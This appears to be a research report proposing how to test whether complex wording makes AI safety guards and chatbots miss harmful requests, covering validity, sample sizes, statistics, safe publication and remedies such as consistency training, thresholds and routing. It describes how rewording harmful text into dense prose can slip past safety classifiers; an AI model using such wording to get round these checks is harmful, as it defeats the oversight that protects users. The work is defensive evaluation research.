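A test has construct validity if its scores reflect what it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes the idea from psychology and stresses that reliable scores aren't necessarily valid. Fog, for example, is consistent but only a rough guide to reading difficulty. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks, and found recurring weaknesses in what the benchmarks measured and how they scored it.

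*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of evidence for validity, including convergent evidence, which means that related measures agree. To check for this, the tester should score every version on Fog, word frequency, dependency distance and surprisal, and have readers rate its difficulty. Surprisal should be calculated with a language model that is not under test. Difficult words should mainly change the word-frequency score, tangled sentences should mainly change dependency distance, and readers should find the version that combines both hardest.

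Discriminant evidence shows that the scores don't reflect something other than what they are meant to measure, so the four versions should get similar ratings for severity and directness. Content validity depends on covering enough of the subject, so the complex versions should include legal, academic and bureaucratic styles. Predictive validity is the extent to which the results hold in actual use. Testing it requires prompts that people really wrote.

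### Choosing the bands

In the matched part of the test, the four versions are the bands. For existing prompts, the tester should choose the cut-offs before looking at any verdicts, because someone who tries enough cut-offs will probably find one that produces a gap.

A single complexity cut-off for all prompts can also separate them by genre. *What is Good?* (2026), a small study of 30 texts, found an average Flesch–Kincaid grade of 12.2 for news and 7.2 for literary prose. A cut-off at grade 10 would put most of the news in one band and most of the literary prose in the other. It is better to divide each genre separately into easiest, middle and hardest thirds.

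Three bands are usually enough. With 1,000 harmful prompts and 90% recall, the margin of error for each band is about 3 points with three bands and 6 points with ten. The regression can use the full range of complexity scores without bands.

### Running the guards and chatbots

Each guard's threshold should be the same for every version. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares guards at their default settings (a score of 0.5 for its own model) and also compares how much harm they catch when limited to flagging at most 5% of safe items. Karne set each guard's threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real conversations, then kept that threshold fixed. The proposal does the same with a limit of 5%, and reports recall and the false-positive rate for each version.

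Setting a new threshold for each version would hide a general drop in scores on complex text. The tester should also report AUC to show whether the guard has become worse at telling harmful text from harmless text.

The tester should send some prompts repeatedly, unchanged, because verdicts can vary by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of comparison, where no true effect exists, a null test. The method it adapts also used positive controls, where the effect is known. A simple positive control here would be to deliberately alter 10% of the recorded verdicts and see whether the analysis detects the change.

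Zhou and colleagues set the chatbot's randomness to zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it changes the model's behaviour and can make the results noisier. Miller instead recommends sampling several answers to each question and averaging the scores. In one of Miller's examples, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions, so adding questions eventually helps more than adding repeats.

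The judge should record whether each reply was harmful, safe or a failure to understand, because an "ambiguous" label can combine very different replies. In Maddula's study, judges agreed least on whether a reply was safe or a misunderstanding, so people should check those replies by hand, especially on the hardest versions.

### How many requests are enough?

According to *EvalSafetyGap*, only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Medical researchers have formulas for planning such comparisons, because the sensitivity of a diagnostic test is the same quantity as the recall of a guard. Stark, Hesse and colleagues (2022), in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, give one for two separate groups. If recall is $p_1$ in the plain band and $p_2$ in the complex band,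 with an average of $\bar{p}$, each band needs

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent harmful items. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power). For a fall from 90% to 80%, this is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 \times 0.505 + 0.84 \times 0.5)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 199$$

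Smaller effects require far more items to detect. A fall from 90% to 85% requires 686 harmful items per band, and a rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to 10% requires 435 harmless ones.

In the proposed test, the same requests appear in every band, which changes the calculation. What matters is how often the guard's verdict differs between the plain and complex versions of a request. Stark and colleagues also give a formula for this paired design. For the same fall from 90% to 80%, it gives:

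| Requests with different verdicts | Caught only in the plain version | Caught only in the complex version | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 56 |
| 15% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 105 |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 148 |
| 26% | 18% | 8% | 197 |

The last row shows the case where the verdicts on the two versions are unrelated. Pairing then barely reduces the number of requests needed, although it still removes the effect of topic. The first row shows the case where complexity causes the guard to miss some requests and never helps it catch others, and about a quarter as many requests are enough. Miller's more general formula gives 71 for that row, so the lowest figure is only approximate. The share of differing verdicts isn't known in advance, so the tester should measure it in a small pilot.

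With 400 requests and a 15% share, the proposed test would have an 80% chance of detecting an overall fall of about 5 points. Each of the five topics would have only 80 requests, so within a topic the test could reliably detect a fall of about 12 points or more.

The requests must be independent, so four versions of one request don't count as four requests, and neither do near-copies like those in AdvBench. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test whose 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. The usual remedy is to calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole requests, each with all its versions, as Karne did.

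### From paired tests to a regression

Suppose the 400 harmful requests give these made-up results:

| | Caught when complex | Missed when complex | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught when plain | 304 | 56 | 360 |
| Missed when plain | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 320 | 80 | 400 |

Recall falls from 90% to 80%. In a paired test like the one Zhou and colleagues used, a split of 56 to 16 among the changed verdicts is very unlikely to be due to chance. They used an exact version of the McNemar test, the standard test for paired verdicts. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* compares several versions of the test and finds that the exact conditional version needs more pairs than the "mid-p" version to detect the same difference. A related test, Cochran's Q, can compare all four versions of each text at once.

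A regression can show whether the effect of complexity depends on topic or length. If *P* is the chance that the guard misses a harmful prompt, the model is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 T + \beta_3 L + \beta_4 (C \times T) + \beta_5 (C \times L) + u$$

*C* is 0 for the plain version and 1 for the most complex one, *T* is the topic, and *L* is 0 for short prompts and 1 for long ones. With five topics, *T* becomes four terms. *u* is the request's own difficulty, which all its versions share. A second regression on the harmless prompts does the same for false positives.

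The two products are the interactions. Suppose β₁ is 0.8 and the guard misses a typical short request on the baseline topic 10% of the time in plain wording. It then misses the same request 20% of the time in complex wording. If β₅ is 0.4, the miss rate for a long request that also starts at 10% rises to 27% in complex wording. The tester can replace *C* with one term for vocabulary and one for sentence structure to separate their effects.

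Because it includes *u*, this is a generalised linear mixed model. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates such models for AI benchmarks. According to *New Report*, a summary by the US standards agency NIST, the researchers tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It gave more precise estimates than simple averages but required more assumptions about the data. It also estimates how difficult each question is, which can expose faulty questions. In a complexity test, if nearly every guard misses one version of a request but catches the other three, someone should check whether that version's meaning changed.

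Keller and colleagues also distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The hypothesis is about harmful requests in general, so the margins of error must allow for how much the results would vary with a different set of 400 requests.

Testing many combinations will make some chance differences look significant. Six guards, three rewritten versions and five topics make 90 comparisons, and four or five would be significant at the 5% level even if complexity had no effect. The tester should therefore choose one main comparison per guard in advance, such as recall on the plain version against recall on the most complex one.

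Holm's method then corrects for the six main tests. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 6, the next below 0.05 ÷ 5 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Meeting the strictest limit would raise the number of items needed per band from 199 to about 308. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies such corrections to every comparison, including those on subsets, so that testers can't correct only for the results they choose to report.

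### Prompts that people really wrote

Rewritten prompts may differ from the dense prose that people produce naturally. To study existing prompts, a tester could adapt the method that Bushee and colleagues used to separate information from obfuscation in earnings calls. Harmless prompts can take the place of the analysts' speech, because their writers have no harmful request to disguise. From a large collection of them, the tester estimates

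$$\text{complexity} = a + b_{\text{topic}} + c_{\text{genre}} + e$$

where genre means, for example, a forum post or a laboratory report. The same equation then gives an expected complexity for each harmful prompt, and *e* is the remainder.

Suppose harmless chemistry questions have an average Fog score of 9 in forum posts and 16 in laboratory reports. These averages are the expected complexity, and a prompt's remainder is its own score minus the average for its genre. A harmful chemistry prompt that scores 16 has a remainder of 7 if it is a forum post and zero if it is a laboratory report. The tester then checks whether the remainder predicts the guard's misses, after controlling for expected complexity, length, severity and directness. If it does, the wording itself may be responsible, but if only expected complexity predicts the misses, topic or genre is the more likely cause.

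This conclusion needs several assumptions:

- The topic and genre labels don't depend on how complex the prompt is. A program that calls every dense prompt "academic" would credit genre with an effect of wording.
- Harmless and harmful prompts on the same topic and in the same genre need equally complex language.
- Each topic and genre includes both plain and complex prompts.
- Nothing else in the remainder affects the guard. For example, a writer's poor English could both change the complexity score and confuse the guard.
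- Prompts did not enter the collection because a guard had caught them.

The last assumption is easy to violate. If the harmful prompts come from the logs of an older guard that missed most dense text, the dense prompts collected will be the ones that were easiest to catch, and a new guard will seem to handle dense text well. Pfohl and colleagues show that when data are unrepresentative in this way, comparisons between groups can be invalid unless the tester makes explicit assumptions about how the selection worked.

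The main value of this analysis is as a check on whether an effect found in the rewritten versions also appears in real text.

### Results that would confirm or refute the hypothesis

A non-significant result doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the test may have been too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* addresses this by fixing equivalence bounds in advance, meaning the largest difference the tester will treat as negligible. A reasonable bound here is a 5-point fall in recall. At that bound, a guard that misses 10% of plain requests would miss 15% of complex ones.

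If complexity has no effect and 15% of verdicts differ, about 370 requests give an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of 5 points or more. The same chance of ruling out a fall of 3 points or more would take about 1,030 requests. The proposed 400 are therefore enough to rule out a 5-point fall but not a 3-point one.

| Result for one guard, plain to most complex version | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Recall falls significantly, by 5 points or more, and AUC falls too | Confirms the hypothesis for this guard, which has become worse at recognising harm |
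| Recall and the false-positive rate both fall, but AUC stays level | Confirms that recall falls, but the fixed threshold explains it |
| Recall falls with difficult words but not with tangled sentences | Confirms a narrower claim about vocabulary |
| The margin of error rules out a fall of 5 points | Refutes a fall of that size for this guard, even if many individual verdicts change |
| Recall falls across existing prompts but not across matched versions | Points to topic or another confounder |
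| The margin of error includes both no fall and a fall of more than 5 points | Inconclusive, and needs more requests |

For a chatbot, the main result is the share of harmful replies. Fewer refusals would confirm the hypothesis only if harmful replies also increased.

A confirmed fall should also remain when the analysis includes only requests with undisputed labels. To count as a general effect of complexity, it should appear in more than one topic. A claim about guards in general would need similar results from most of the guards tested.

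### Publishing the results safely

Barocas and colleagues point out that releasing everything about an evaluation lets others check and reuse it, but also makes misuse possible. Their example is Gender Shades, a study of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The researchers gave access to their photographs only for non-commercial research, so companies that wanted to test their own programs could only recreate the collection approximately.

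The tester can publish more than that from a complexity test, because half of its prompts are harmless. All 1,600 harmless prompts can be released, along with the analysis code and the instructions to the raters. For the harmful prompts, the tester can publish complexity scores and verdicts under random identifiers, without the text. The identifiers shouldn't reveal which public benchmark request each prompt came from, since that would show which requests get past a guard when reworded.

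Developers could still test their guards on the harmful rewrites if an independent body held the texts and ran the guards itself. NIST has announced a programme of this kind, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, which tests models on hidden data in a closed environment. Its first three tasks concern image analysis. In a similar programme for text, a developer would submit a guard and receive its recall and false-positive rate for each band. Keeping the prompts hidden would also prevent developers from training on them and inflating their later scores.

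## What can developers do if accuracy varies with complexity?

Developers could retrain the guard, move its threshold, simplify text before the guard reads it, or send difficult texts to a stronger model or a person. No published study appears to have tested any of these on harmful and harmless texts sorted by complexity. The evidence comes from related problems:

| Remedy | Main cost | Closest evidence |
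|---|---|---|
| Train the guard to score paraphrases alike | Paraphrases and one GPU | Six guards on reworded chatbot answers |
| Use an adjustable risk score | Training a new guard | One guard at three levels of strictness |
| Set a threshold for each complexity band | Labelled texts in every band, and more false positives | Detectors of AI-written text |
| Simplify before screening | An extra model, and lost meaning | Language tasks unrelated to safety |
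| Add complex examples to training | Writing and checking the examples | Guards trained on indirect or specialist wording |
| Send difficult texts to a larger guard | More computing and delay | Pairs of guards on six public test sets |
| Send difficult texts to a person | Staff time and delay | Speed and agreement of annotators |

### Training guards to score paraphrases alike

*Guarding the Meaning*, a November 2025 paper from Qualcomm, describes a way to make guards less sensitive to wording. The researchers reworded only chatbots' answers, so their results may not apply to prompts.

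A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the answers, rephrased each one several times and judged whether each new version kept the meaning. The researchers tested its judgements on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs it accepted as equivalent, people had rated only 64% as very similar. Accepting only its most confident judgements raised this to 92%, but missed over 93% of the real paraphrases. Some errors got through, including one that treated "Prevent any unauthorized access" as a paraphrase of "Don't let anyone in", although the first would let authorised people in.

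The guard gives each version a score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Training then pulls all the versions of an answer towards a shared target by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

where $p_i$ is the score of version *i*, $\hat{p}$ is the target and *n* is the number of versions. The obvious target is the average score, but this pushed the guards towards calling everything safe and slightly lowered their accuracy. The researchers instead chose a target that depends on how the scores are spread:

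- If a few versions score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile.
- If a few versions score much less safe than the rest, it is the 75th percentile.
- If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th percentile, slightly on the cautious side.

The method needs no human labels and runs on a single GPU. Across the six guards, the average flip rate, meaning the share of answers for which any paraphrase gets the opposite verdict, fell from 36.1% to 14.9%. Average accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 66.3% to 67.9%, a relative gain that the paper gives as about 2.5%.

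The drop in flips is smaller than it looks. The researchers calculated a rate for each of three confidence groups and averaged the three, so moving answers between groups can change the result. Temperature scaling, which makes scores less extreme but can't change a verdict at a threshold of 0.5, also lowered the average, from 36.1% to 21.1%. Grouping answers by the verdict on the original answer is simpler and shows less improvement. Flips fell from 68% to 45% among answers the guards had flagged, but rose from 1.6% to 2.6% among those they had passed.

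The researchers also tested four styles that the guards had not seen in training, including legalese, the closest of the four to complex prose. Confidently unsafe answers flipped less often for all six guards, but confidently safe ones flipped more often for three. The results combine legalese with Shakespearean English, melodrama and pirate talk, so they don't show how well the method worked on legalese alone.

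### Consistent but wrong

A guard can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong, for instance if it passes every version of a harmful text. After training, the smaller ShieldGemma's flip rate fell from 35% to 6.5%, but its accuracy rose only from 48% to 49%.

Consistency training can even spread an error. Suppose a guard scores five wordings of one harmful answer. It correctly flags two plain versions, scoring them 0.10 and 0.20, but wrongly passes three dense versions, scoring them 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. Most of the scores are high, so the target is the 75th percentile, 0.85, and training would teach the guard to pass the plain versions too. If three versions were plain (0.10, 0.15 and 0.20) and two were dense (0.80 and 0.90), the target would be 0.15, and training would correct the dense versions' scores.

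A developer could avoid this by having people label the plain version and using that label as the target for every wording. This would give up the method's main saving, and nobody appears to have tried it for text complexity. Either way, the developer would need to remeasure recall and the false-positive rate at each level of complexity after training.

### Adjustable risk scores

In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard that gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100, so operators with different rules can set different thresholds. The score measures severity rather than the probability that the text is harmful, and the "high" tier starts at 60.

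Ding and colleagues created training data by having a large language model score texts using written criteria for five levels of severity. They then rescaled the scores to fit each text's existing label, putting safe texts between 0 and 40 and unsafe ones between 30 and 100. A raw score of 50 becomes 20 for a text labelled safe and 65 for one labelled unsafe. They first trained the guard on these examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for naming the right category of harm and getting close to the target score.

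An operator can use the preset thresholds of 20 (strict), 40 (moderate) and 60 (loose), or try every threshold on a small labelled sample and keep the best. Ding and colleagues chose thresholds from a sample for both FlexGuard and Qwen3Guard. FlexGuard's F1 on prompts was 84.0 under strict rules and 78.3 under loose ones, while Qwen3Guard's fell from 83.0 to 67.1.

Part of both drops comes from how F1 is calculated. Half of the test texts count as harmful under the strict rules but only a quarter under the loose ones, and F1 falls when harmful texts are rarer. Tuning for F1 can also produce a useless threshold. Llama Guard 3's tuned score under the strict rules was 66.7, the same score a guard would get by flagging everything. When texts vary in complexity, a developer would do better to maximise recall within a fixed limit on false positives.

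A score is also more useful if it is calibrated, so that about 80% of the texts with a score of 0.8 are harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that temperature scaling worked better for responses, while correcting for the score a guard gives to a blank input worked better for prompts. A developer could fit such a correction separately for complex text, but none of this work did so.

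### A threshold for each complexity band

If a guard's scores are lower on complex text, a lower threshold for that text could recover the missed harm. The cost depends on why recall fell. Suppose two guards both have 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate on plain text, and both catch only 75% of harmful complex text. The table shows invented results for 100 harmful complex texts and 900 pieces of harmless technical writing:

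| Guard and threshold | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A, same threshold as for plain text | 75 | 9 |
| Guard A, lower threshold | 90 | 45 |
| Guard B, same threshold as for plain text | 75 | 45 |
| Guard B, lower threshold | 90 | 135 |

Guard A still separates harmful from harmless text as well as before, but all its scores have dropped. A lower threshold brings it back to 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Guard B has become worse at telling the two apart, so with a lower threshold it flags six more harmless texts for each extra harmful one it catches. Harmful texts are usually much rarer than in this example. If only 10 in 10,000 complex texts were harmful, Guard B would catch one or two more of them at the lower threshold and flag about 1,000 more harmless ones.

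In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text with a separate threshold for each range of text length. Their target was to wrongly flag 5% of human writing. With its threshold set on 200-token passages, the detector Binoculars flagged 29% of 10-token human passages. Another detector, with its threshold set the same way, fell below the target and flagged only 1% of the shortest human passages. Developers therefore can't assume that complex text needs a lower threshold.

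Separate thresholds brought the average false-positive rate to 5% at every length, but Binoculars then caught only 10.5% of 10-token AI-written passages, compared with 59% of 200-token ones. Short passages contained too little evidence for any threshold to fix this. Janga and Zhan therefore let the system decline to give a verdict in length bands where recall is too low. A safety guard could send those texts to another reviewer instead.

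A band can also hide differences between kinds of text. Using the same threshold, one detector wrongly flagged 13.2% of 50-token Wikipedia passages but only 0.8% of 50-token news passages. A single threshold for "complex" text might similarly work for legal writing but not for chemistry.

Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection*, set separate thresholds for groups defined by length, formality, sentiment and the personality suggested by the writing. Replacing a single threshold of 0.5 with these group thresholds reduced their average measure of the gaps between groups from 0.89 to 0.61, while accuracy barely changed (63.4% against 63.8%). Formality is the attribute closest to text complexity, but the headline results combine all four.

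Setting different thresholds for different levels of complexity would also require a reliable complexity score. Scores for short prompts are unreliable, so changing a single word could move a prompt into a band with a different threshold.

### Simplifying text before screening

Developers could also have a language model rewrite a dense text in plain words and give the guard that version. This would help only if the rewrite kept whatever made the text harmful.

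*How May I Help You?* (Van, Tang and Surdeanu, 2021) tried automatic simplification on two tasks unrelated to safety. In one, a model had to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy on this task fell from 82.8% to 71.1% with one simplifier and to 33.3%, the level of guessing, with the other. One rewrite changed "Tourism is not very big in Spain" to "Tourism is very big in Spain".

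These simplifiers are old, but small language models can make the same kind of mistake. *Towards Trustworthy Lexical Simplification* (2025) describes a Llama model that replaced the Spanish word for "unbalanced" with the word for "balanced". The model gave this error a high probability, so a filter that removed low-probability rewrites would have kept it.

A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes when simplifying text, but a developer who can afford to run one on every dense text could use it to classify the original directly. Developers could also screen both the original and simplified versions and act on the riskier verdict. This would protect against meaning lost in simplification, but it could nearly double the false-positive rate. It would also catch fewer extra texts than expected if the safety classifier is unreliable on simplified text, and Anschütz and colleagues found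 that simplification alone often changes a classifier's label.

A more promising variant keeps the original text and has the guard state the user's intent before giving a label. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people describe the user's intent in one sentence for each of 1,275 difficult prompts. Guards trained to write the intent and then the label did better than guards trained to write only the label. Also rewarding a guard for describing the intent accurately gave the best average result on five public tests. Asking an untrained model for the intent was less reliable, because its descriptions differed from people's more than people's differed from each other's. Most of these prompts were deliberate attempts to get past a guard, so the result may not apply to ordinary dense prose.

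### Adding complex examples to training

If a guard's training data contains few complex harmful texts, the direct remedy is to add more. The best evidence for this is that a guard became less accurate on specialist prompts when Choi and colleagues removed specialist examples from its training data. Van and colleagues also found small gains, of up to two points, from adding simplified copies to the training data.

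Karne tested a similar remedy for indirect wording. Training Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in three wordings, from indirect to blunt, raised its recall from 24% to 98% on requests that the chatbot would answer. Training on the same requests without the extra wordings raised it to only 42%. But training on all three wordings also made the guard flag more harmless text. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data removed the false positives on indirect phrasing, and recall was still 89%.

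Karne also tried adding harmless prompts that look alarming, a common remedy for false positives. That undid all the gains on outside tests, because the guard learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign of harmlessness. For text complexity, the equivalent would be to include both harmful and harmless examples at every level of complexity, so that the guard doesn't learn to use complexity as a cue.

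Adding rewritten requests to the training data is probably the best remedy to try first if the problem is missing training data or a learned shortcut. It doesn't slow the classifier down in use. Most of the extra work is checking that each rewrite keeps the original request's meaning. The developer must also keep the test requests out of the training data.

### Sending difficult texts to a stronger reviewer

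Developers can screen every text with a small guard and pass difficult ones to a larger guard. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a small program to choose which texts to pass on, using cases where the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 was wrong and the 8-billion-parameter version was right. Sending about 20% of texts to the larger guard raised average F1 on six test sets from 0.672 to 0.755, about the same as using the larger guard for everything. On one set of prompts, the combination took half as long as the larger guard alone.

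The choice of larger guard matters. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had lower recall than the small one on four of the six sets, and its advantage came mostly from fewer false positives. When Lee and colleagues used IBM's Granite Guardian as the larger model, recall on WildGuard's test prompts rose from 69% to 87%. A developer who wants to catch harm that the small guard misses should check the larger guard's recall on complex text before sending such text to it. Karne found that combining two monitors rarely beat the best single monitor at the same false-positive rate, because the monitors tended to miss the same requests.

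Deciding what to send is also difficult. The small guard's uncertainty was a poor guide in Lee and colleagues' tests, and uncertainty can't flag a dense text that the guard gets confidently wrong. Developers could instead send every text above a certain complexity score. That rule is plausible but untested, and most of the texts it selected would probably be harmless.

Human review is much slower. Ding and colleagues' annotators labelled about 25 texts an hour from scratch, or 90 when they corrected a model's suggestions. A service that sent 10,000 texts a day to people would need 400 hours of work a day if they labelled from scratch, or 111 if they corrected suggestions. But the faster method may lead reviewers to accept the model's mistakes.

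People disagree about difficult texts too. In Ferrao and colleagues' study, annotators judged whether prompts were harmful, and their agreement was only 0.55 (Cohen's kappa). A second reviewer could reveal such disagreements but would double the cost, and someone would still have to decide which verdict was right.
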